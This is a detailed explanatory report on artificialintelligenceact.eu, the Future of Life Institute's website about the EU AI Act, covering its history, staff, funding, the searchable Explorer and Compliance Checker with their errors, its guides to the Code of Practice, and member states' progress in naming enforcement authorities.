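# artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Future of Life Institute's website on the EU AI Act

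## What the website is, who runs it and who pays for it

artificialintelligenceact.eu is a website about the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Visitors can search the text of the law, answer a questionnaire about which duties may apply to them, and read guides to the law and to the way the EU and its member states are carrying it out. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit from the United States, owns and maintains the site. On the Future of Life Institute's *About us* page there, FLI gives its purpose as reducing "large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies". It also lobbies the EU on the same law that the site explains.

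No EU body has any part in the site. A visitor could easily think otherwise, since the address ends in .eu and the homepage is titled "The EU Artificial Intelligence Act". The Future of Life Institute names itself in the footer and writes in *The AI Act Explorer*, the page with the searchable text, that the resource "is not associated with the European Union". The EU's own institutions publish under europa.eu, where the European Commission, the EU's executive, runs an official information site on the Act, the AI Act Service Desk.

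In July 2026 the website's menu had three sections, on the Act's text, implementation and compliance, and readers could switch between English, French, German and Spanish. In August 2026 the Future of Life Institute's homepage for the site, *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, linked to 27 articles. Most are guides, but three are job adverts for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest AI models, and their deadlines passed long ago.

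### The law in brief

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021 (Bhandari, 2022, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). On the site's homepage, FLI sorts AI systems into three risk categories. The Act bans systems that create an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring by governments. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must meet detailed requirements. The Act leaves most other systems unregulated.

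This is a simplification, because Article 50 of the Act sets transparency requirements for some systems that are neither banned nor high-risk. For example, people must be able to know that they are talking to a chatbot. The Commission usually counts these systems as a separate level.

Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The duties depend on the model, regardless of how it is used. Every provider, the company that develops a model and markets it under its own name, must document the model and give information to the companies that build on it. Providers of the most capable models, those with what the Act calls "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk.

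The Act applies in stages, and the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended it and changed the dates. In April 2026 the European Commission still listed the remaining dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It also added two paragraphs to the Act's list of prohibited practices, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. *Instant EU AI Act Compliance Tool*, a page by the software vendor Aimperia, cites the amended Article 113 for the new high-risk dates.

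| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement begins on general-purpose AI models; transparency duties of Article 50 apply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment (previously 2 August 2026) |
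| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, listed in Annex I (previously 2 August 2027) |

The Omnibus changed the deadlines for high-risk systems, so sites that explain the Act have to update their guides. Any guide written before July 2026 and not revised since will give the wrong dates.

### How the site grew

The oldest dated page is Risto Uuk's *The AI Act* (2021), from 27 August. It holds only a heading and a newsletter sign-up box. It could well be left over from building the site, so it is weak evidence that the site was public by then. Uuk works on EU policy at FLI, which published its position paper on the Commission's proposal the same month.

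The website probably launched in October 2021, though it may have launched in the last days of September. *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (Eryk, 2021), dated 28 September, opens with FLI's recommendations on the Act but doesn't mention a website. The next newsletter, *FLI October 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021), sent readers to "the dedicated website we recently launched". It is dated 10 December, but Gilgallon almost certainly wrote it before 29 October, because it invites applications for fellowships with that deadline. Another clue is that the homepage's introduction still cites a bill that Brazil's Congress passed "in late September 2021" as a sign of the Act's influence abroad.

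Risto Uuk set up the website, according to his biography at the online magazine Tech Policy Press. When he and Brakel advertised a job on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2022, they were FLI's whole EU team.

At first the site tracked a bill on its way through the EU's institutions, and the tools came later. The questionnaire, which FLI calls the Compliance Checker, probably dates from the second half of 2023. An earlier version of the homepage, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, was still up on 1 May 2024 and introduced the questionnaire as "a new tool". It also described the Act as "still in negotiations", with three rival versions. Those must be the versions of the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit. Parliament adopted its version in June 2023 and the negotiators struck a deal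 that December, so that description fits only the months between.

The AI Act Explorer, the site's searchable text of the Act, was online by 15 February 2024, the date of the first correction in its changelog. FLI replaced the draft with the final Official Journal version on 24 July 2024, a week before the law entered into force.

Since then, most of the new material has been about implementation. Daedalus Digest's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a feed that logs the site's posts, lists a guide to whistleblowing from August 2025 and one on modifying AI systems from that November. For 2026, it lists guides for staffing businesses (17 March), on enforcement against providers of general-purpose models (31 March) and on Article 50 (14 May). By mid-August, it also listed articles on AI therapy and on two of the Act's advisory bodies.

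The largest change of 2026 is a new version of the Explorer. By 8 August the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was inviting visitors to try it as a beta, "rebuilt from the ground up for 2026". The old Explorer has only the Act, to which the new one adds the Code of Practice (a voluntary code from July 2025 that providers of general-purpose models can follow to show compliance) and other documents. It has the official text in all 24 EU languages, and readers can view versions side by side and link to a single paragraph. FLI also promised a chatbot that would answer questions, marked "coming soon".

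### The people

Risto Uuk, who set up the site, is Head of European Policy and Research at the Future of Life Institute. His staff biography, *Risto Uuk*, credits him with helping to shape part of the AI Act that the site explains, namely the provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. He is also a doctoral researcher at KU Leuven, a university in Belgium, and sits on an AI advisory board to the Estonian government.

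Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, is FLI's Director of Policy and leads its advocacy worldwide. FLI lists Taylor Jones, a member of its communications staff, under design and web management. Jones takes feedback on the tools, which used to be Uuk's job. In the spring of 2024, FLI's *The AI Act Explorer* still gave Uuk's address for comments, but by 28 July 2025 FLI's *How will the EU AI Act affect my AI system?* (2025), a flowchart version of the Compliance Checker, gave Jones's. Santeri Koivula, an EU Fellow at FLI, put together the site's whistleblowing guide, and five compliance professionals from outside FLI wrote its guide to modifying AI systems.

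FLI has maintained the "About us" page less carefully than the tools. On 31 May 2026, 22 months after the Act entered into force, the page still described the site as covering "the proposed EU artificial intelligence law". It also gave Uuk an older title, EU Research Lead. The newsletter sign-up box still used the word "proposed" in July. *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, on FLI's main website, describes the site accurately, without that word. The error is harmless in itself, but it shows that a page on this site can stay out of date for nearly two years.

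### The newsletter and podcast

Uuk also edits the EU AI Act Newsletter, which FLI publishes every two weeks on Substack and advertises on the site. The 19th issue, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022), covers 29 November to 12 December 2022. At one issue every two weeks, the first would have appeared in the spring of 2022, about half a year after the site's launch. Later issues support that estimate, averaging one every 15 days from issue 19 to issue 115, on 24 November 2026.

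The newsletter's format has barely changed since 2022, when an issue had a section on the legislative process, now called "Developments", and one called "Analyses". Each item is a one-paragraph summary of an announcement, an article or an open letter, with a link. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported under "Developments" on meetings of two of the Act's advisory bodies and on a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out. Under "Analyses" he summarised a *Financial Times* report on the EU's push for global AI rules and an open letter that urged EU leaders to enforce the Act in full. He also covered the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

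The issue comes with a voiceover of about nine minutes. Recordings of Uuk's newsletter go back at least to issue 52, of 14 May 2024, the earliest listed in a podcast directory. In December 2025 the Substack page was called "The EU AI Act Newsletter". By the time of Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), published on 6 October, it was called "The EU AI Act: Newsletter & Podcast".

### The money

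As far as outsiders can tell, FLI pays for the site from its general funds, which came largely from Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In 2021 he made what FLI calls a "major unconditional contribution". InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on a website that tracks advocacy groups, puts it at $665.8 million. FLI's tax filings, reproduced in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, are consistent with that figure, showing that contributions rose from about $480,000 in 2020 to $670.5 million in 2021.

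Little of this money is in FLI's accounts today. FLI's assets fell from $537 million at the end of 2021 to under $12 million a year later. In 2022 it recorded $379 million in expenses and a $90 million loss on asset sales. Its expenses were about $16 million in both 2021 and 2023, so most of the $379 million cannot have been running costs.

The Future of Life Institute's independently audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that FLI received $45.2 million that year, over 99% of its revenue, from the Lightcone Foundation, a related non-profit with FLI's executive director on its board. FLI held net assets of only $4.3 million, yet in its *Finances* it says it covers its costs from "funds functioning as an endowment", and it also describes part of Buterin's gift as an endowment. This suggests that Lightcone holds what remains of Buterin's gift and passes it on to FLI year by year, though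 FLI does not state this in either document.

FLI says Buterin has no role in its decisions. Its other backers have given much less. Elon Musk funded its first grant programme shortly after its founding in 2014, and the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists $1.9 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's five directors, has also donated. FLI refuses money from governments, Big Tech and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, a group that it now says includes Musk's SpaceXAI.

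FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, up from $17.4 million in 2024. Of the 2025 total, $26.7 million went to grants to other charities, $5.8 million to media and outreach, and $5.0 million to staff.

FLI declares its spending on lobbying in Brussels separately in the EU Transparency Register (number 787064543128-10), where organisations that try to influence EU policy report what they spend. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute*, which checks claims about FLI against that entry, gives €446,619 for 2024 (the page's headline has a dollar sign, but the register entry is in euros). The sum includes staff salaries and payments to the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors, and is roughly 3% of what FLI spent that year.

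FLI publishes no figure for the website alone. It breaks its spending down by type, and the site's costs could be counted under staff, contractors or outreach. Some may also be included in the lobbying figure, because Uuk does policy work and edits the newsletter. FLI lists artificialintelligenceact.eu as one of four websites of its own in its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). The same entry records the Lightcone money as an unrestricted donation, so Lightcone did not earmark any of it for the site.

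## The searchable text of the law and the Compliance Checker

The newest version of the AI Act Explorer, FLI's searchable text of the law, includes the AI Omnibus amendments of July 2026. In late August, the Compliance Checker still used the text from before those amendments, and some of the explanations beside the checker dated from before the Act was final.

### What the Explorer contains

The Act has 113 articles, 13 annexes and 180 recitals. The recitals are numbered paragraphs that come before the articles and explain their purpose. They create no duties of their own, but lawyers use them to interpret the articles. In the Explorer, each article, annex and recital has its own page, and articles link to the relevant recitals. The Future of Life Institute thanks Kai Zenner, who worked on the Act as an adviser in the European Parliament, for a table that matches recitals to articles.

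Article pages in the old version also have a short summary, which FLI edits. An AI tool called CLaiRK writes the summaries, and Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation, supplies them. Some contain mistakes. The Article 4 summary online on 1 May 2026 said companies must make sure that their employees are "well-educated about AI". The article itself required only measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy. The July 2024 summary on the *Article 113* page has a worse error. It lists parts of the Act that apply after six, 12 and 36 months, but omits the general rule that the rest was to apply after 24. Two poor summaries out of a hundred or so don't prove that the others are bad, but it's safer to read the article as well.

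### Keeping up with a changing text

FLI put the Explorer online while the Act was still changing, and the changelog shows some of the work this involved. In early 2024 the text was a negotiators' draft with provisional numbers such as Article 68a and Recital 60i+1. On 15 February FLI fixed an error in Recital 8a, crediting an explanation by Aleksandr Tiulkanov. On 26 February it added nine missing recitals and 11 missing articles, including Article 3, which contains the Act's definitions. The definitions may have been on the wrong page rather than missing, because the 15 February entry mentions a definition "in Article 2".

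Parliament then adopted the Act on 13 March with new numbering throughout. FLI renamed and reordered its pages on 11 April and corrected the references and links between them on 16 April. Because of the renumbering, article numbers in older notes can lead to the wrong rule. For example, the duties of deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work, moved from Article 29 to Article 26, and Article 29 now covers applications from bodies that want to assess high-risk systems.

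On 2 May 2024 FLI uploaded Parliament's corrected version of 19 April and called the content "unlikely to change any further", which held true for about two years. FLI added the Official Journal version on 24 July, 12 days after its publication, and this is the last entry in the log. At least one leftover from the drafts remained in August 2026, when the introduction still described the Act as having "12 main titles", though the final Act has 13 chapters and no titles.

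### The rebuilt version and the Omnibus

The Future of Life Institute announced the rebuilt Explorer in spring 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, as a beta at a temporary address. Its most valuable addition is probably the official text in all 24 EU languages. The old Explorer offered machine translations, which have no legal standing, while the official versions are all equally authentic. A lawyer who finds a phrase ambiguous in English can now view the German or French text beside it. The planned chatbot was still "coming soon" on 27 August.

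On that date, a month after the Omnibus entered into force, the old Explorer still used the text of June 2024. By early October FLI had article pages in a new layout with the amended law. FLI's *Article 6*, as it stood on 7 October, has three new paragraphs, 1a to 1c, on AI in regulated products. Under the first two, for example, AI that serves only convenience or quality control does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The page also gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

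An amending regulation lists only the changes, so FLI's combined text saves readers from having to fit them into the original. Michael also published his own combined text in *AI Act as amended by Omnibus*, complaining that amended EU law is "really hard to read". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks up every change and was last updated on 30 July. There is also an official consolidated text, which the education site Eduverse reproduces in *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

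The new pages have their own faults, mainly in the definitions attached to legal terms. In Article 6, a provider "shall be subject to" a registration duty, but "subject" is given the definition meant for people who take part in real-world tests of AI. Presumably the software matches words regardless of meaning. On the *Article 26* page, the definition of "serious incident" breaks off at "any of the following:", before the list of what counts as one. The text of the articles is unaffected, but Article 3 is the safer place to check an important definition.

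### How the Compliance Checker works

Companies have reason to want help classifying their AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* cites a study of 106 business AI systems by the German initiative appliedAI. The researchers classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but couldn't classify the other 40%.

FLI offers the Checker as a web form and as a flowchart, dated 28 July 2025, that shows the form's logic. The flowchart has 15 questions in four groups. Those marked E determine the organisation's role, those marked HR determine whether the system is high-risk, the one marked S determines whether the Act covers the case at all, and those marked R determine whether special rules apply. Some answers add a duty, while others change the organisation's role, for instance from deployer to provider, which brings far heavier duties.

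Users fill in the questionnaire once for each AI system, and again for each role if they have several. The six roles are provider, deployer, importer, distributor, product manufacturer and authorised representative, which acts in the EU on a provider's behalf. FLI prints the legal definition of an AI system at the top of the flowchart, but users decide for themselves whether their software meets it.

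Take a private retailer in the EU that buys software to rank job applicants and uses it as delivered:

| Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| #E1: What is your role? | Deployer | AI literacy duty |
| #E2: Have you rebranded the system, changed its purpose or substantially modified it? | No | Continue |
| #HR1: Is it for cars, aircraft or similar products (Annex I, Section B)? | No | Continue |
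| #HR2: Is it for toys, medical devices or similar products (Annex I, Section A)? | No | Skip #HR3 |
| #HR4: Does it fall in a sensitive area (Annex III)? | Yes, employment | Continue |
| #HR5: Does it pose a significant risk of harm? | Yes | High-risk |
| #S1: What is your link to the EU? | Established there | In scope |
| #R1: Is it one of the most capable general-purpose models? | No | Continue |
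| #R2: Does an exclusion apply, such as military use? | No | Continue |
| #R3: Does it do anything on the list of prohibited practices? | No | Continue |
| #R4: Does it make deepfakes or have another function with transparency duties? | No | Continue |
| #R5: Are you a public body, or do you provide public services? | No | End |

Question #HR5 is the hardest to answer. An employment tool can fall outside the high-risk category if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that only converted CVs into one format might qualify. But the exception never applies to profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. Ranking applicants by their likely performance is clearly profiling, so the retailer has to answer "yes".

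The flowchart is unclear at this point. For everyone except providers, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists both "High-risk" and "Become a Provider" as the result. Taken literally, this would give the retailer the duties of the company that made the software. FLI can't mean that, because #R5 is a question for deployers of high-risk systems. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider only after a change of the kind listed in #E2, so FLI probably meant "Become a Provider" to apply only to companies that had reported such a change. The retailer had not, so it remains a deployer.

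Two other steps in the flowchart look wrong. Under Article 2, very little of the Act applies directly to AI in products such as cars and aircraft, the subject of #HR1, but FLI attaches this exception to #HR2 and #HR6, which cover toys, medical devices and similar products. A maker of medical AI that followed the flowchart exactly could wrongly conclude that it had almost no duties. In #R5, FLI tells only public bodies and providers of public services that they must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. Article 27 also requires this of deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance, so a bank that answered "no" would miss the duty. The web form may handle these cases better than the flowchart.

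### The result and the current law

The retailer has two sets of duties, on AI literacy under Article 4 and on the use of high-risk systems under Article 26. The flowchart does little more than refer to Article 26 for the second set. Under that article, the retailer must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor how the system works. It must make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must also tell people when AI helps to make decisions about them, which here means the applicants. They must tell their workers too if a system affects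 them.

The Article 26 duties don't apply yet, because the Omnibus postponed them for recruitment software to 2 December 2027. The flowchart gives no dates, so the retailer can't learn from it how long it has to prepare. Of the flowchart's results, only the literacy duty already applies, and FLI's wording of it is out of date. According to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, an overview of the amendments by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados, companies must still promote adequate knowledge of AI among their staff but no longer have to ensure a specific level.

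The classification itself still holds because the amended Article 6 keeps the rule on profiling. In less obvious cases, a user will need more than the Checker's hints. The European Commission was supposed to issue guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but published only a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. The Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* advises starting from the purpose the provider has specified. A buyer like the retailer should therefore ask the vendor how it classified the software before answering #HR5.

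The amendments matter more for some other users. The Omnibus banned certain AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Article 113* gives 2 December 2026 as the amended date from which these bans apply. The list of prohibited practices in #R3 comes from the original Act and includes neither practice. Unless FLI has changed the form since August, the maker of a "nudifier" app could answer "none of the above" and get no warning.

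### Errors fixed and errors left

The Checker's changelog records mistakes that hid duties from users and others that showed them duties they didn't have. Until 26 March 2024, a bug kept deployers from seeing their main duties, so the retailer in the example would not have seen them. FLI does not say how long the bug had been there. Until 16 April 2025, the form treated authorised representatives as providers and gave them duties that were not theirs. Until 3 July 2025, importers and distributors saw obligations even if their system was not high-risk.

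FLI also added some duties to the Checker late. The AI literacy duty began to apply on 2 February 2025, but FLI did not add it until 15 April, along with the fundamental rights assessment. A question on the most capable general-purpose models followed ten days later. Most of these changes were part of a thorough overhaul that month, in which FLI also moved the high-risk questions towards the start to prevent errors in unusual cases.

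On 26 August 2026, the newest entry in the log was still dated 3 July 2025. The log has no entry for the switch to the Official Journal text, so FLI could have made small changes without recording them. But FLI still listed the June 2024 version as the text behind the tool and told users to expect more information about national enforcement "in 2024".

The answers to frequently asked questions on the same page are even older. FLI gives the maximum fine for prohibited practices as €40 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It attributes this to Parliament's position, so a careful reader may realise that it comes from a draft. The final maximum is €35 million or 7%, as the technology site Dataconomy reported in July 2025. The mistake makes no difference for companies with turnover above about €570 million, because 7% of their turnover exceeds both fixed amounts. Two answers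 also use draft article numbers. FLI sends small businesses to Article 55 for support, but in the final Act that article sets duties for providers of the most powerful models, and support for small businesses is in Article 62.

FLI recommends that users seek professional legal advice and follow national guidance. This is sensible for any such questionnaire, especially one that lags behind the law. FLI says it stores a user's answers only if the user asks to receive the results by email, which is good for privacy.

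### The Commission's tools of the same names

The European Commission introduced its own "AI Act Explorer" and "Compliance Checker" in *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform*, dated 8 October 2025. The names were already causing confusion in July 2025, when Dataconomy wrote of "the EU's accompanying compliance checker". The EU did not have one until three months later, so Dataconomy most likely meant FLI's.

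Unlike FLI, the Commission also offers a form for sending questions to a team of experts who work with the AI Office. Its platform started in English, French and German, and the Commission promised all 24 languages for early 2026. The Commission's checker was still in beta in April 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker*.

In *The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025), the law firm ZwillGen tried out both of the Commission's tools. The firm liked the checker's clear steps and links to the exact articles, but found it gave little help with the hardest questions. Users had to know already whether they were a provider or a deployer, and whether they had a general-purpose model or a system built on one. In ZwillGen's experience, clients need the most help with these questions. To determine whether something was an AI system, the checker listed five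 features from the legal definition, and the tester apparently had to tick all five for the system to qualify. Most of the pop-up notes only repeated the law, though some had useful examples. ZwillGen advised treating the checker as "a starting review, not a decision engine".

Much of this criticism would apply to FLI's checker, which also starts by asking users for their role and explains the options with the Act's own definitions. FLI does at least tell organisations with several roles to answer the questions once for each role.

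ZwillGen was more positive about the Commission's Explorer, praising its article summaries and lists of relevant recitals. It noted some unofficial explorers had features the Commission's lacked, such as recitals matched to single paragraphs and search results that showed the term in context. It didn't name those explorers, so it may not have meant FLI's.

The French law firm DDG compared FLI's tools with the Commission's in *Understanding and Applying the EU AI Act* (2025). It called FLI's an "intuitive and educational entry point" and the Commission's an authoritative framework for formal compliance. This comparison carries little weight because DDG doesn't describe testing either set of tools and gets the start date of the Act's prohibitions wrong by six months.

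No published test of FLI's checker was found, though one may exist. FLI credits Tomas Bueno Momcilovic, a researcher at the German institute Fortiss, with stress-testing the form's logic, but gives no date or results.

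## Guides to the law, the Code of Practice and national implementation

FLI's guides explain the law clearly, but some are badly out of date. In May 2026, its guide for small businesses still described the Code of Practice as a draft, ten months after the final version came out. FLI did update its overview of national authorities in June 2026 and its page on the AI Office on 31 August.

### The general guides

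The "High-level summary of the AI Act" is presented as a ten-minute read covering everything a reader needs to know. Taylor Jones posted it on 27 February 2024, before Parliament had adopted the law. A repost shows that the Future of Life Institute revised it on 30 May to match Parliament's corrected text. Copies of that version can't include the Omnibus, which came two years later.

The PDF version, *AI Act overview* (2024), has a short passage on general-purpose AI that is easy to check against Article 53 of the Act. According to the passage, every provider must supply technical documentation and instructions for use, comply with the Copyright Directive and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with a free and open licence need only comply with the Directive and publish the summary, unless the model presents a systemic risk.

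The summary is broadly right, but it simplifies. The Act's copyright duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and the "instructions" are documentation for companies that build on the model. The simplification about open models matters more, because under Article 53(2) the exemption applies only if the provider publishes the model's parameters, including the weights, with information on its architecture and use. A company that chose an open licence but kept its weights private would not qualify, though it could easily conclude from the summary that it did.

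The Future of Life Institute's *Implementation Timeline* is far more detailed than the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. It runs from July 2024 to August 2031 and labels most deadlines with who has to meet them, such as member states or providers. The Commission's timeline has eight dates and ends in August 2028, so it omits later deadlines that FLI includes, such as the one on 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

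In March 2026 FLI's timeline still had the original dates for high-risk systems, which were correct at the time. But FLI had last updated the page on 1 August 2024, so it is worth checking for a newer date at the top before using it now. If there isn't one, the Commission's timeline is safer, as is the amended Article 113, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. FLI's timeline has also been wrong from the start about a Commission report due nine months before 1 August 2029, giving the date as 1 December 2028 instead of 1 November.

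The Future of Life Institute's guide for small businesses lists the Act's concessions to companies with fewer than 250 employees. These companies get free, priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test AI systems under an authority's supervision. Assessment fees must take account of a company's size, and the Commission is to provide simpler documentation forms. Small companies' fines are capped at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, rather than the higher. For a prohibited practice, a company with a turnover of €5 million therefore risks at most €350,000 instead of €35 million.

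The guide also explains that a small company building a product on someone else's model doesn't have to find out whether the model has systemic risk, because the company's own duties depend on what the product is for.

The part on general-purpose AI is the weakest. In May 2026 FLI still cited the Code's second draft, which had separate performance indicators for small companies. FLI's own summary of the final Code doesn't mention these indicators, but says small companies can give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help. The guide's count of 15 models above the computing threshold for systemic risk dates from February 2025.

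FLI's evidence on sandboxes is also weak. FLI cites a British sandbox for financial technology, where companies that successfully completed testing received 6.6 times as much investment. Companies able to pass the test were probably more attractive to investors anyway, so the figure shows little about the sandbox's effect.

Two guides from spring 2026 need to be read with care because of developments that July. In August the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was still introducing its March guide for staffing businesses with the claim that the EU "now regulates those tools as high-risk systems", but the requirements for such tools don't apply until December 2027. FLI's guide to Article 50, published on 14 May, is subtitled "What providers and deployers must do by August 2026". That date is still right for most of the article, but according to the European Commission, certain providers whose systems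 generate synthetic content and were on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to mark that content as AI-made, as Article 50(2) requires. The guide also came out two months before the Commission's official guidance on the article, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

### The Code of Practice

FLI has an introduction to the Code, last updated on 14 August 2025. FLI's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), dated 30 July, summarises every commitment in the Code and states at the start that providers can also show compliance in other ways. FLI's copy of the Code includes the warning that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

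The transparency chapter has a single commitment, on documentation. Signatories fill in a standard form on each model's design, training data, energy use and permitted uses, and keep it for at least ten years. They must give the AI Office the latest version on request, and should normally give companies that build on the model the information they need within 14 days.

The copyright chapter mostly covers how companies collect training data from the web. Signatories agree not to get around paywalls, to avoid sites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers, and to obey robots.txt, a file in which website owners can tell automated programs to stay away. They must also take technical steps against infringing output and give rights holders a contact for complaints. FLI rightly adds that a company can follow the whole chapter and still break copyright law, because the courts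 decide what that law requires.

The safety and security chapter is much longer, with ten commitments, and applies only to models with systemic risk. As FLI presents it, a signatory first writes a framework that sets out how it will manage risk. For each model it must then consider at least four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
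- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

The company tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm could be, and compares the result with risk tiers it defined in advance. The tiers need a safety margin because tests can miss some of a model's capabilities. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to reduce it, for example by restricting use, and assess the model again before going ahead. It explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office.

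Signatories must also report serious incidents, within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

This is a faithful outline of the chapter, and its account of who has to follow the chapter matches the European Commission's. The details are less reliable. In the executive summary, FLI says signatories must submit the Model Report "prior to release", but further down it says the report is due by the time the model goes on the market, with a possible 15-day extension if the company sends an interim report. The second version matches the Code. FLI also calls the report "mandatory" in the executive summary, which is true only for companies that have signed the Code.

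Some of the paraphrasing is also wrong. The Code lists "human uplift studies" among the ways to test a model. These measure how much a model helps people do something, such as plan an attack, compared with people who don't have it. FLI's summary calls them "human enhancement studies", which sounds like research on improving the human body. It also changes "lighter-touch" evaluations to "lighter tough" ones. A lawyer or safety researcher should use the summary to find the right measure and then read the Code itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an independent explainer on the same chapter.

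### Who counts as a provider, and how the rules are enforced

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) marks one of its pages as outdated. "Providers of General-Purpose AI Models — What We Know About Who Will Qualify" covers the AI Office's preliminary guidelines of April 2025. FLI later added a notice at the top that links to its overview of the July 2025 guidelines, which explain what a general-purpose model is and who has duties for it. But in September 2026 the first item in FLI's menu on general-purpose AI was still "Overview: Providers of GPAI Models". This is probably the outdated page, so visitors who start at the top of the menu would reach it first. The guide for small businesses could use a similar notice.

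The enforcement page, from March 2026, is more ambitious than the others. It covers Chapter V of the Act, the rules for general-purpose models. Only the Commission can enforce these rules, through the AI Office, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also states. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

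FLI also explains how others can prompt the Commission to act. A company that has built a product on a model can complain about the model's provider. The scientific panel of independent experts can vote by majority to send the AI Office a formal alert, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

FLI suggests a third route, for ordinary people. Under Article 85, anyone can complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account and can ask the Commission to use its powers against the provider of a model. The first step is doubtful because Article 85 refers to the "relevant" authority, which could mean that complaints must concern the AI systems that the authority supervises. FLI says its reading "remains to be confirmed in practice". It is equally open about the uncertainty of its view that the Act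 could cover a model sold only outside the EU if another company builds it into a product for the EU market. FLI wrote the page before the Commission's powers took effect, so there were no cases to test either interpretation.

### National authorities

The Act leaves most supervision of AI systems to the member states. Each needs a market surveillance authority to enforce the rules, and a notifying authority to approve and monitor the bodies that test and certify AI systems. Member states had to name both by 2 August 2025, but only nine of the 27 had done so by 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's overview of national implementation plans.

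| Status in June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both authorities named (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Draft law, announcement or one authority named (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither named (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

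The countries have organised supervision very differently. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. All 27 countries have also named authorities to protect fundamental rights, from one each in Hungary and Latvia to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain.

The overview is the best maintained of the guides on implementation. Its entry for Poland includes a parliamentary vote from six days before the update. The entries for countries that have done little are weaker. For Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece, FLI names the ministry or office that represented the country at a meeting in September 2024, 21 months before the update. FLI asks readers to send in what they know, so "unclear" could sometimes mean only that nobody has written in.

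In its entry on Austria, FLI reports that the country has set up an AI service desk at its broadcasting and telecoms regulator but has not yet appointed the authorities. Government sources confirm that the regulator, RTR, runs such a desk. They do not prove that the authorities are still unappointed, which depends on the absence of any announcement.

The Danish and Italian entries conflict. FLI calls Italy the first EU country to pass a national law implementing the Act, and says that law took effect on 10 October 2025. It also says a Danish law naming Denmark's authorities had already taken effect on 2 August. FLI may have meant that Italy's law was the first to go beyond naming authorities, but it doesn't say so.

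Laura Pliauškaitė keeps a similar directory at the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The directory separates authorities that a country has officially designated from those that appear only in a draft law or announcement.

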